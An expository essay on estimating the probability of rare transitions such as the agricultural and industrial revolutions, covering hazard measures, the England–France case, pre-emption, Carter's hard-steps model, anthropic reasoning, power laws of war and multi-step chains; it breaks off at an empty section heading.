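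Person-years make sense if transitions come from ideas and every person has the same small chance of having the decisive one. The economist Simon Kuznets argued similarly in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses whose discoveries benefit everybody. But the chance per person may change over time. Roodman cites research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showing that returns to research have been falling for decades, so a modern person-year may produce fewer fundamental discoveries than an ancient one did. Garfinkel adds that Kremer's model probably exaggerates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times. If early farming populations grew mostly by clearing more land, each extra person added little to the chance of a transition.

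The best justification for measuring time in economic doublings is ignorance about scale. Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. If such a threshold exists and nobody knows even its order of magnitude, it is as likely to lie between one and two times the present size of the economy as between two and four times, so each doubling has about the same chance of crossing it. The same reasoning explains why a 1 per cent increase in research could serve as a trial in Davidson's method.

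Hanson mentions a variant in which the number of chances to discover a new mode is proportional to the current size of the economy. This gives a fourth measure, the most extreme, in which the hazard is constant per unit of output. A transition within a century would then be close to certain, because at 2.5 per cent growth the world will produce roughly as much in the next three decades as in all its history. One objection is that most of the output in history has been produced since 1820 without another transition.

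Recent work in growth theory gives a reason to be careful about measuring time in doublings. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence from many countries and periods that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) points out that standard theories produce steady percentage growth only if the spillovers from innovation have exactly the right strength, which observations of firms and products do not confirm. If world output rose each year by a constant amount equal to 2.5 per cent of its present level, the next century would contain 1.8 doublings instead of 3.6, and the next thousand years only 4.7. The estimated probability of a transition would fall from 37 to 22 per cent for the century and from 94 to 45 per cent for the millennium. Additive growth doesn't rule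 out transitions, because the size of the yearly increments can change, as it did in the distant past according to *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022), which introduced the idea.

A direct test would compare regions that had little contact with one another. If people are the right measure of time, the more populous regions should have tended to change first. Roodman considered fitting his model to separate regions before 1500, when they were less connected, but he judged the records for the Americas and Africa too short and uncertain. He also found that studying Eurasia alone changes little, because it makes up so much of the world total.

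A forecaster therefore has to spread her belief over several measures, and even a little doubt about the yearly one can raise her estimate considerably. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the hazard is constant per year, counting from the start of farming, which gives a 1.2 per cent chance of a transition in the next century. If she puts the remaining 10 per cent on economic doublings, her estimate rises to 3.8 per cent, and if she puts it on person-years, to 6.7 per cent. To defend a figure near 1 per cent, she would need to be almost certain that the growth of population and output does not affect when transitions happen.

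## What one past occurrence shows about how likely it was

Whichever measure of time they use, these estimates count the transition to industry as a case, though a single case could have been almost inevitable or a fluke. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in economic history, where many historians have reasoned that because England industrialised first, it must have been the most likely country to do so.

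### England, France and a football match

Crafts (1975), in *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, argued that this does not follow. Crafts, an economic historian, concentrated on two inventions that started the mechanisation of cotton spinning, the spinning jenny and the water frame. He assumed that if France had made them first, it would have had the first industrial revolution. A statistician trying to explain their timing might write

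*Y* = *a* + *b*₁*X*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*X*ₙ + *e*,

where *Y* is the date at which a country makes the inventions, the *X*s are possible causes, and each *b* measures how much one cause matters. The error term *e* covers everything else that affects the date.

Historians have proposed many possible causes (the *X*s). van Neuss (2015), in *Why did the Industrial Revolution Start in Britain?*, sorts them into seven groups, from geography and population to politics and science. But there is only one observation of the outcome (*Y*), so nobody can estimate the coefficients (the *b*s). Adding the countries that industrialised later hardly helps, because they were imitating the first. Crafts notes that some of the coefficients could have the opposite sign to the one historians expect, which would make a supposed English advantage a handicap.

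The error term means that countries with the same conditions could make the inventions at different dates, so the country with the worse chances can win a race that happens once. Crafts compares this to the 1932–33 FA Cup, in which Walsall beat Arsenal, a far stronger club, 2–0. Nobody would conclude that Walsall would have won most of a long series of matches. (If the error term reflects only our ignorance of further causes, England did have some decisive advantage. If it reflects real chance, England needn't have had one.)

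The French and British economies were also more alike than the result suggests. According to figures Crafts takes from the economist Walt Rostow, income per head rose by 27 per cent in France and 29 per cent in Britain between 1700 and 1780, while industrial output more than quadrupled in France and doubled in Britain. France granted more patents than England in the first half of the eighteenth century, and French inventors came very close to inventing the spinning jenny at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s.

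Crafts goes too far, though, when he says that the result allows no inference about the earlier odds. If *p* is the chance, as of 1740, that England would industrialise first, and every value from 0 to 1 is initially treated as equally likely, then England's success raises the probability that *p* was above a half from 50 to 75 per cent. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reach the same figure for a woman who knows she was born in Wales but has never learned the population of any country. She should be 75 per cent confident that Wales has more people than the United States. Wales actually has fewer, which shows that a single observation is weak evidence.

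We know that Arsenal was the better team from its results in many other matches. Historians also need evidence other than the result to show that England was the favourite to industrialise first. Rostow pointed to the scale of Britain's inventive effort and the number of its entrepreneurs. In *Industrialization*, Crafts (2014) reviews two more recent accounts and finds them attractive but unproven.

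Robert Allen argues that inventors developed the new machines in Britain because high wages and cheap capital and energy made it profitable to do so there. He estimates that buying a spinning jenny in the 1770s returned 38 per cent a year in England and 2.5 per cent in France, and lost money in India. Crafts replies that the jenny would have paid even at French wages if it had cost as little in France as in England. It would also have paid at English wages from 1650, more than a century before James Hargreaves invented it, so the incentive can't explain why he invented it when he did.

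Joel Mokyr credits the Enlightenment, which in his view encouraged practical experiments, spread their results and improved the incentives for entrepreneurs. Crafts objects that Mokyr measures none of these effects, and that many of the better policies came late. If either Allen's or Mokyr's account is right, the probability that Britain was the favourite should be higher than 75 per cent. But both men already knew that Britain had industrialised first when they chose which of its features to examine.

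### Why the eighteenth century?

In 1975, Crafts separated the question "Why England?" from the question "Why the eighteenth century?" Someone in 1700 might have had good reason to think that the inventions of the Industrial Revolution would almost certainly come by 1800, without being able to say where. Rostow similarly believed that if Britain had not gone first, another country would soon have done so, probably also with cotton. An estimate for the whole world needs only an answer about timing, because a transition that began in France would count just as much.

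By 2014, Crafts thought that Britain's early industrialisation was much easier to explain than when technology began to advance faster. He suggested that the chance of a key invention was small in any one year but large over a long period. If the chance were 2 per cent every year, the invention would have an 87 per cent chance of arriving within a century, but a one in ten chance of taking more than 114 years. Industrialisation would then be nearly inevitable in the long run, but its date would depend largely on luck.

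The economic historian Gregory Clark, whose work van Neuss summarises, finds no advance in efficiency comparable to the industrial revolution anywhere between 10,000 BC and 1800, and regards it as a unique break. This is evidence against a high hazard of such a transition throughout those 12,000 years, but it leaves open how high the hazard had become by 1700.

### When the first success ends the race

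Industrialisation may have become likely even though only one region started independently, because the others may not have had time to do so. Under pre-emption, the first occurrence of an event prevents later independent ones, so there will be only one case even if the event was likely.

Suppose ten regions each have the same yearly hazard *h* of starting to industrialise. In the third column of the table, the regions have no effect on one another. In the fourth, once one region starts, no others do.

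| Yearly hazard in each region | Average wait for the first start | Expected starts in 1,000 years, regions isolated | Most starts possible with pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,000 years | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 100 years | 6.3 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10 years | 10.0 | 1 |

With pre-emption, the count is one in every history where anything happens at all, so it gives no information about *h*. The waiting time does. Ten regions have a combined hazard of 10*h*, and the chance of a first start after *W* years is proportional to

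10*h* · exp(−10*hW*).

The likelihood of the observed waiting time *W* is highest when *h* is 1/(10*W*), but a single waiting time is a poor guide to the hazard. If we give every order of magnitude of *h* equal prior weight, the 90 per cent range for the combined hazard, 10*h*, runs from about 0.05/*W* to 3/*W*, a sixtyfold spread.

We also have to decide when the wait began. If the ten regions were ready by 1500, the wait was about 250 years and the best estimate for each region is 0.04 per cent a year. If they were ready when farming began, the wait was about 11,750 years and the estimate is 47 times lower.

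In practice, pre-emption takes time because news and goods have to travel. With an *h* of 0.001, industry would have a 95 per cent chance of starting somewhere within three centuries. If the other nine regions then had 50 years before the first one's influence reached them, the chance of at least one more independent start would be 36 per cent. If they had 3,000 years, we should expect between eight and nine more. Industry spread from Britain to Belgium, France and the United States, and then to Japan and Russia by the end of the nineteenth century, whereas farming took millennia to cross continents. The many origins of farming and the single origin of industry are therefore compatible with the same hazard in each region.

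France's later record also does not show whether it would have industrialised on its own. Crafts points out that most French industrialisation came after the Napoleonic Wars, when French firms could copy English technology and had to compete with it.

Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist, left much of his work unpublished, so it couldn't pre-empt other scientists by discouraging them from looking for the same results. Others later made a number of the same discoveries, after delays of varying length. Had Cavendish published, those discoveries might have looked like ones only he could have made. The sociologist Robert Merton used cases like this to argue that discoveries rarely depend on one particular person. The case may not carry over to an industrial revolution, however, because Cavendish's discoveries were much smaller and many people were working on similar problems.

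### Innovations that look unique

In *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, Vermeij (2006) compared 23 supposedly unique evolutionary innovations, such as the genetic code and feathers, with 55 that evolved repeatedly. The supposedly unique ones tended to be much older. Vermeij's explanation is that many of them also evolved in other lineages, which died out without leaving recognisable traces.

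Small groups of species are especially easy to lose. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) cites Vermeij's finding that when several lineages had evolved the same feature fairly recently, half to three quarters of those with a fossil record contained five species or fewer. The paper also gives the example of photosynthesis, which the ancestors of plants and many algae acquired over a billion years ago by absorbing a bacterium. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would almost certainly not know that it had acquired photosynthesis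 separately.

Vermeij's other explanation is pre-emption. Bacteria evolved ways of living on light at least twice, using different pigments. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues that these two systems took up all the available ways of living on light, so newcomers could not compete. A successful innovation may also destroy the conditions that produced it. Life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, then added oxygen to it through photosynthesis.

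In UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, an account of his study, Vermeij argues that innovations like photosynthesis, bones and even human language are such good ideas that they would appear again if life started over. His comparison doesn't establish this. The age pattern is what we would see if evidence disappears over time, but it is hard to tell whether evidence of other origins was lost or those origins never happened.

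Another industrial revolution in the past few thousand years would have left ruins and records, so we are unlikely to have missed one. Early attempts at farming are more likely to have gone undetected, since a band that planted wild cereals for a few generations and then gave up would have left little for archaeologists to find.

### Steps that observers depend on

Even with pre-emption, the waiting time is evidence of how likely the event was, but it is much weaker evidence if nobody could have been there to measure it unless the event had happened. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only some histories contain observers.

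The physicist Brandon Carter described the best-known example in 1983. Intelligent life took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, and *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* estimates that the brightening Sun will make the planet unfit for complex life in about another billion. Evolution and the ageing of stars are different processes, so it is surprising that they take similar amounts of time. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. If so, observers exist only on the rare planets where it evolved in time.

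In his model, intelligence requires several hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), a later paper of Carter's, defines a hard step as one that is against the odds within the allowed time. Let there be *n* such steps, which have to happen in order, with tiny constant hazards λ₁, …, λₙ. The probability density for completing them at times *t*₁ < *t*₂ < … < *t*ₙ is

λ₁ exp(−λ₁*t*₁) · λ₂ exp(−λ₂(*t*₂ − *t*₁)) · … · λₙ exp(−λₙ(*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋₁)).

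Because the hazards are so small, every exponential is close to 1, and the product is close to λ₁λ₂…λₙ whatever the dates are. If we know that all *n* steps happened within a time *T*, this constant cancels out, and every ordered set of dates is about equally likely. It is as if someone had thrown *n* darts at random at a line of length *T*. They cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, each with an average length of

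*T* / (*n* + 1).

When steps typically take far longer than a planet's habitable period, their spacing on the planets that complete them all barely depends on how hard they are. If a planet is habitable for 5.2 billion years and must complete four steps that each take 100 billion years on average, its chance of completing them in time is about 1 in 3 million. If each step takes 10,000 billion years on average, the chance is about 1 in 300 trillion. In both cases, on the rare planets that succeed, the steps are on average just over a billion years apart, and about a billion years remain after the last one.

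Carter first estimated one or two hard steps, because he thought the Earth would stay habitable for about 5 billion more years. Later researchers have preferred four, five or six, because only about a billion years are left, and one found that even 12 would fit. The formula gives only the average gap between steps. With five steps, the standard deviation of a single gap is about 85 per cent of its mean, so the model does not strongly predict evenly spaced steps.

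### How improbable were the steps?

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) used Carter's argument to estimate the hazard rates of four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. They calculated how likely the dates of these transitions would be under different rates. To correct for observer selection, they divided each likelihood by the probability that all four transitions would finish while the Earth was habitable.

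The dates rule out very fast steps, since a step that usually takes a million years would not have taken a billion, but they don't rule out slow ones. As the expected time grows, the corrected likelihood levels off above zero, because any observers would find that the steps had been completed, however improbable those steps were.

The team began by giving equal weight to every order of magnitude of waiting time, up to 10 billion billion years. This put a combined probability of 18 per cent on hazard rates that gave intelligent life more than a 1 per cent chance of appearing in time. Using the dates reduced that probability to 0.03 per cent.

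How improbable the steps appear depends a good deal on the prior's upper limit for their expected times. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues acknowledge that the fossils fit long and extremely long waits equally well, so the choice between them depends only on the prior. In a version with three steps, they would have to cap the expected time for each at about 40 billion years to give even a 10 per cent probability to rates at which intelligent life has more than a 10 per cent chance of arising. They consider such a cap unreasonably strict, because nobody knows how some of the steps happened. The dates are therefore consistent with extremely improbable steps, but the claim that the steps were that improbable comes largely from the prior.

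Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps, and think the timing may have depended on when the Earth's environment became suitable. People could not live permanently in an atmosphere with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and oxygen reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of the planet's history. Complex cells and animals need much less, but there was probably too little even for them during the first half of that history. If each step happened soon after conditions allowed it, our late arrival doesn't require any improbable events. Steps that seem to have happened only once may have happened at other times in lineages that died out, or the first occurrence may have prevented later ones.

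Mills and his co-authors present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter. They accept that five popular candidates for hard steps are spaced fairly regularly, about 0.84 billion years apart, which fits the hard-steps model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version in which the last steps had to wait for oxygen. It gave more weight to fast steps, but still put over 60 per cent of the probability on hazard rates that gave intelligent life less than a one in a trillion chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also argue that any alternative has to explain why some of the evolutionary transitions took so long. Mills and his co-authors can answer that the later ones had to wait for oxygen, which came from photosynthesis and accumulated slowly, but this doesn't explain why the wait should be close to the lifetime of the biosphere.

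Evidence that a step happened a second time, independently, would be far more useful than a more precise date for the first. Observers can exist only if each step has happened at least once, so this selection effect can explain the first occurrence of even an extremely improbable step. Observers don't need a second occurrence, and its chance falls towards zero as the expected waiting time grows. Finding a second origin of life would therefore rule out the most extreme waiting times. They are already ruled out for multicellular life, which has evolved more than 40 times.

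### Does our existence count as evidence?

Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues' correction assumes that our own existence is no evidence of how likely intelligent life was. A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, gives possible worlds more weight if they contain more observers. A universe with 10 billion civilisations would get a billion times the weight of an otherwise equally plausible one with ten. Under this rule, extremely slow steps become very unlikely, because they would leave too few observers. A drawback is that the rule also favours almost any theory that implies an enormous population, however strange.

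Brewer and colleagues propose a compromise that counts both the chance that a particular observer exists and the chance that she, out of all observers, is the one doing the reasoning. This avoids favouring universes just because they contain more observers. They conclude that life could still be rare even though it started early on Earth. They must still choose which observers to include, which is the reference class problem again. They argue informally that any class will do if it is large enough for the question.

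The same disagreement affects estimates of catastrophe. No one can look back on an event that killed everyone, so a record without such events may make the world look safer than it is. This argument, known as the anthropic shadow, also applies to events that are only sometimes fatal. If a certain kind of eruption had a 50 per cent chance of ending humanity each time, survivors would on average find half as many eruptions in their past as the true rate implies.

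Critics reply that survival is evidence of low risk. Our species has existed for about 3,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 0.1 per cent a century, we would have had a 5 per cent chance of lasting this long, and at 10 per cent a century we would have had practically no chance. If our existence counts as evidence, we can therefore reject the higher risk, and the anthropic shadow disappears. This inference fails if we take our existence as given, because survivors would find no extinction in their past at either level of risk. But taking survival as given is hard to accept in everyday cases. A man who has played Russian roulette a hundred times and is still alive has good reason to suspect that the gun wasn't loaded, even though he could not have observed his own death.

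### Farming and industry

Observer selection clearly affects what we can infer from the origin of life and the evolution of intelligence, since no observer could exist without them. It affects inferences about farming and industry much less, because hunter-gatherers and the farmers of 1700 were observers too. By the population estimates used earlier, people had lived about two thirds of all human person-years before industry began, so not every observer was bound to see an industrial world.

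Selection might matter in a narrower sense. Carter sometimes described the outcome he wanted to explain as a scientific civilisation, and almost everyone who calculates the hazard of growth transitions lives in an industrial society. Ordinarily, one transition, to industry, in the 12,000 years since farming began favours a rate of one per 12,000 years over a rate of one per million years by 31 to 1. But if only people in industrial societies count as observers, industry had to happen before anyone could ask the question, and the same record favours the slower rate by 1.7 to 1.

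That is probably too narrow a class. A philosopher in ancient Athens who asked how often human life changes as much as it did with farming would have had one case to work from, whereas we have two. It would be odd to discard the second case merely because we live after it. Even on the narrow view, one origin of farming would have been enough to produce us, so selection cannot explain why people in the Americas and New Guinea also began farming independently.

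## Estimating from precursors, smaller events and chains of steps

The record contains at most two transitions, however one reads it. For some rare events, forecasters can get round a shortage of cases by using other evidence from the same system, such as how often the event nearly happened, how often smaller events of the same kind happened, or how likely each step towards it is.

### A vote that decides an election

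No single vote has ever decided a US presidential election, but Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, estimated the chance that one would. Nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there. One person's vote therefore matters only if the state is otherwise tied (or one vote from a tie) and its electoral votes then settle the national result:

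P(vote decides) = P(state tied) × P(state decides the election | state tied).

Near-ties give a rough value for both factors. In 18 per cent of the state results studied, the Democrat's share was between 48 and 52 per cent. In a state with 2 million voters, that range covers 80,000 possible vote counts, so an exact tie has a chance of about 0.18/80,000, or 1 in 440,000. The second factor is the chance that the state's electoral votes decide the election. In 2 of the 11 elections from 1948 to 1988, a switch of 50 electoral votes would have changed the winner. A state with 10 electoral votes would settle about a fifth of those. Halving the result, because casting a vote has half the effect of switching one, gives 1 in 55. The product of the two factors is about 1 in 25 million.

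That is an average over close elections and landslides. For a particular election, Gelman and his co-authors prefer a forecast based on polls, the economy and past voting, with its margin of error. For 1992, this method gave a typical voter about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, and a voter in Vermont 1 in 3.5 million. In landslide years such as 1972, the chance was below 1 in 100 million in every state. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012) did the same for 2008 in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* and found a chance of about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote mattered most.

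Earlier researchers often treated each vote as a coin toss. In a state with 160,000 voters, this would make the result vary by about an eighth of a percentage point, but real state results differed from the forecasts by about 3 points.

Near-ties are good evidence for how often ties occur because they differ from ties by only a few votes. Of 20,597 elections to the House of Representatives between 1900 and 1992, 585 had a margin below 1,000 votes, 293 below 500, 49 below 100 and 6 below 10. The count shrinks roughly in proportion to the margin, so it is reasonable to extend the pattern down to a single vote.

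Civilisation-scale transitions may have had near misses too. The Natufians settled among wild cereals before returning to a mobile life, and French inventors almost produced the spinning jenny in the 1740s. But nobody can tell from the record how near these came, or how often such episodes lead to a transition. Suppose a forecaster expects one near miss per century. If 1 in 100 near misses becomes a transition, the chance of a transition that century is about 1 per cent. If 1 in 5 does, it is about 18 per cent.

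Anyone estimating a risk from near misses also has to decide which events count. Rowe and Beard ask whether an aeroplane has to pass within one metre of a building or within two to be a near miss. Leaving out borderline cases makes the risk look too small, but including them makes the estimate depend on personal judgement. They add that Martin Hellman, who used nuclear near misses to estimate the risk of war, left some cases out to avoid seeming alarmist.

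### From small wars to large ones

Small events can help to estimate the chance of a large one if sizes follow a regular pattern. In a power law, the proportion of events that reach at least size *x* is

P(size ≥ *x*) = (*x* / *x*ₘᵢₙ)^−(*α* − 1),

where *x*ₘᵢₙ is the size at which the pattern starts and *α* controls how quickly large events become rare. Suppose *α* is 2 for fires in some forest. Among 1,000 fires of at least one hectare, we should expect about 100 of at least 10 hectares, 10 of at least 100 and one of at least 1,000. The chance that the next fire burns 10,000 hectares or more is then 1 in 10,000, even if none that large is on record.

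Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that wars break out at a constant average rate. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested this on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and a later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), explains the results. The 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law with an *α* of 1.53, so wars ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. Together, these patterns give a 43 per cent chance, in any 100 years, of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War, which killed 16.6 million people in battle.

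Clauset calculates that if American heights followed a power law with their present average, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people at random would see a long run of tiny ones and could easily miss the giants. A period with few large wars is hard to interpret for the same reason. Only five wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began between 1940 and 2003, compared with 19 between 1823 and 1939, but simulations in which the risk of war never changes produce a period at least that peaceful 62 per cent of the time. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically convincing evidence of a lower risk. Statisticians at the University of Oslo reached partly different conclusions from the same data.

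The range of estimates widens quickly for wars larger than any on record. Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile* reports that Clauset estimated a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, with a 5 per cent chance that the wait is under 400 years. Much of this uncertainty comes from *α*, which has a standard error of 0.07. Lowering *α* by one standard error, with the other figures fixed, gives a median wait of about 580 years, and raising it by one standard error gives about 3,000.

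These figures also assume that the pattern continues past the data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extended a power law for deaths in terrorist attacks to cover all of humanity, and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction within 50 years. The data covered three orders of magnitude, and the extension added seven more. If the line curved down very slightly, the answer could be more than a thousand times lower. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2026) found in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* that civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, which is some evidence of such a downward curve in civil wars.

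It is hard even to fit a power law to transitions, because no obvious quantity measures both small and large changes in how people live, as battle deaths do for wars. Hanson measures the speed-up in growth, but only farming and industry register on that measure, which leaves two large events and no small ones to extrapolate from. One could instead measure the share of humanity that an innovation reached, but matches have reached nearly everyone without transforming production. That share also cannot exceed 100 per cent, so no power law could continue beyond it.

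### Ten steps at 80 per cent

A forecaster without near misses or smaller events can split the path to a transition into steps. If all the steps are necessary, the chance that they all happen is

P(*S*₁) × P(*S*₂ | *S*₁) × P(*S*₃ | *S*₁ and *S*₂) × …,

where each factor is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Ten steps at 80 per cent give 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7 per cent. The multiplication is correct if 80 per cent really is the chance of each step given the ones before it. People often estimate each step on its own instead, which gives the wrong answer when the steps are related.

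Suppose a project has ten steps, and there is an even chance that conditions favour the whole project. If they do, each step has a 95 per cent chance of success, and if they don't, each has a 65 per cent chance. Each step on its own then has an 80 per cent chance of success, and the chance of completing all ten is 31 per cent. Someone who has seen the first nine succeed should give the tenth a 94 per cent chance, because nine successes are strong evidence that conditions are favourable.

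In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming that he had to survive six stages, each with a 50 per cent chance. Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate was far too low, although a single upset cannot prove that. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages, since a candidate who survives one is probably stronger than he looked.

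Alternative routes also raise the probability. Engineers represent such routes in fault trees, diagrams in which an AND gate requires all its inputs and an OR gate requires only one. The table shows how much these choices matter.

| Chain | Chance of completion |
|---|---|
| Ten independent steps at 80% | 10.7% |
| Ten steps at 80%, correlated as above | 31% |
| Three independent routes, each with ten such independent steps | 29% |
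| Ten steps, each with two independent ways to succeed at 80% | 66% |
| Five independent steps at 80% | 33% |
| Twenty independent steps at 80% | 1.2% |

The last two rows show how a forecaster can change the answer by changing the list. If she splits the same ten steps into twenty, each step's probability should rise from 80 to about 89 per cent to keep the total the same, but she will probably raise it too little because of partition dependence. Rowe and Beard note that every cause in a fault tree has causes of its own, so there is no natural place to stop dividing. Small errors in each step can also produce a large error in the total. If the true figure for each of ten steps is 75 or 85 per cent instead of 80, the total is 5.6 or 20 per cent.

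An estimate based on a chain of steps also needs a deadline. Suppose each of ten steps has an 80 per cent chance of happening within 100 years of the previous one, at a constant hazard. The chance of finishing all ten within 100 years of the start is then about 1 in 130,000, because the ten waits must add up to no more than 100 years. The chance of finishing within 1,000 years is 96 per cent. A chain leading to one particular technology gives only a minimum for the chance of a transition, since a different technology, or a collapse, could produce one without any of those steps.

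### Models that produce an industrial revolution

Economists have built models in which an industrial revolution emerges from assumptions about people, land and ideas. Charles I. Jones, then at Stanford, set out one of them in Jones (2001), *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*. It relies on the same loop between population, ideas and output as the models of smooth acceleration. The number of new ideas in a period is

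Δ*A* = *δ* · *L*ᴬ^*λ* · *A*^*φ*,

where *A* is the stock of ideas, *L*ᴬ is the number of people looking for new ones and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* allows for people duplicating one another's work, and *φ* for old ideas making new ones easier or harder to find. Because the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Living standards can keep growing only if ideas outpace this effect, which requires

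*λσ* / (1 − *φ*) > 1 − *β*,

where *σ* measures how strongly ideas raise output and *β* how strongly labour does.

Suppose *λ* is 0.5, *σ* is 1 and *β* is two thirds. If *φ* is 0, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.33, so growth can continue. If *φ* is −1, so that doubling the stock of ideas halves what the same researchers discover, the left side falls to 0.25 and sustained growth is impossible. Whether an industrial revolution happens in the model can therefore depend on an assumption about how hard ideas are to find.

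Jones concludes that something like an industrial revolution is inevitable for a range of parameter values, but that its date is sensitive to those values and to outside shocks. The most important shock is an improvement in property rights, which he measures by the share of output that goes to inventors. In his simulation, people produced about 110,000 times as many new ideas a year in the twentieth century as in 25,000 BC. This increase is the product of a factor of 108 from a larger population, 4 from earlier knowledge and 245 from better rewards for inventors. Without the twentieth century's improvements in property rights, the simulated revolution would have come more than 300 years later.

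But Jones feeds these improvements into the model from outside, so it shows what followed from them but gives no probability that they would occur. By contrast, in the models of Galor and Weil and of Hansen and Prescott, something like an industrial revolution is inevitable from the start. In Robert Lucas's model, it happens only if the return to education and skills rises for some reason outside the model.

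To get a probability from such a model, a researcher would have to assign probabilities to the possible parameter values and shocks, run the model many times and count how often an industrial revolution occurs by a given date. The result would depend largely on the assigned probabilities, and we have only one industrial revolution to check them against. It would also apply only to the last transition, because Jones's model describes steady growth in the long run and contains no further transition unless someone adds one.

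### When the argument itself may be wrong

Each of these methods gives a probability on the assumption that its argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, correct for this with

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*),

where *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound. Suppose a safety report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance in that case, its overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

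The second term can dominate estimates for transitions as well. Counting two transitions in 300,000 years gave 0.08 per cent for the next century. Suppose a forecaster is 80 per cent confident in that argument, including its constant yearly hazard, and would otherwise say 10 per cent. Her estimate should be

0.0008 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.0206,

or about 2.1 per cent. Some 97 per cent of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so even a perfect count of past transitions would hardly change it. Her fallback figure matters much more. If it were 5 per cent, her estimate would be 1.1 per cent, and if it were 20, it would be 4.1.

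The correction can also lower an estimate. The doublings method gave 37 per cent for the century, and with the same confidence and the same 10 per cent fallback, the correction reduces that to about 32 per cent. The correction has its largest proportional effect on very small probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist discussing the danger of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A mistake in the reasoning is far more likely than that.

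Ord and colleagues distinguish between errors in a calculation, errors in the model behind it and errors in the underlying theory. An influential argument for the safety of an earlier collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, much higher than the risk it estimated, which was below 2 in a billion a year. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the safety case ignored an observer selection effect. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, 20 to 40 million years, was wrong because physicists of his time did not know about radioactive heating. A theory of economic growth could similarly omit the cause of the next transition.

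A second, independent argument lowers the chance that an estimate rests entirely on flawed reasoning. If two arguments each have a 20 per cent chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is only 4 per cent. But arguments about transitions often share evidence. If the transitions to farming and to industry are not events of the same kind, every estimate that counts them together has the same flaw.

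## When a mechanism seen in small systems tells us about a large one

Even if the next transition is unique, the process behind it may be common. For example, someone might expect a transition because people reinvest productivity gains in finding further gains. There is only one world economy, but researchers can study thousands of firms and regions that reinvest in this way to see whether the gains build up or fade away. The value of this evidence depends on whether what happens in a firm would also happen in a civilisation, not on whether the transitions to farming and industry were events of the same kind.

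### Testing nearby

Hanson made the case for this approach in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that people can invent new theories and mechanisms far too easily, so a plausible one counts for little until someone has tested it. Testing is easiest on familiar subjects, where we know a lot. We know much less about distant subjects such as the far future, so when we forecast them we have little choice but to rely on ideas that have worked on familiar ones, and we should not use those forecasts to try out new ideas.

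Companies often ask Hanson whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, can forecast distant ones. He says they can, but that anyone who doubts the method should test it on many similar short-term forecasts, where it can be compared with other methods. He applies the same rule to growth. If a business plan promised a thousandfold return because many of the demand models considered predicted explosive growth, Hanson would answer that very few million-dollar investments have ever earned billions, and that few nations or species have grown a thousandfold.

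Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas that were testable before it appeared. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to foresee it reasonably well. A transition may come from a process that has no small-scale version. Testing ideas on smaller systems would miss such a process, but that is no reason to trust an untested theory instead.

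### When several theories fit the same cases

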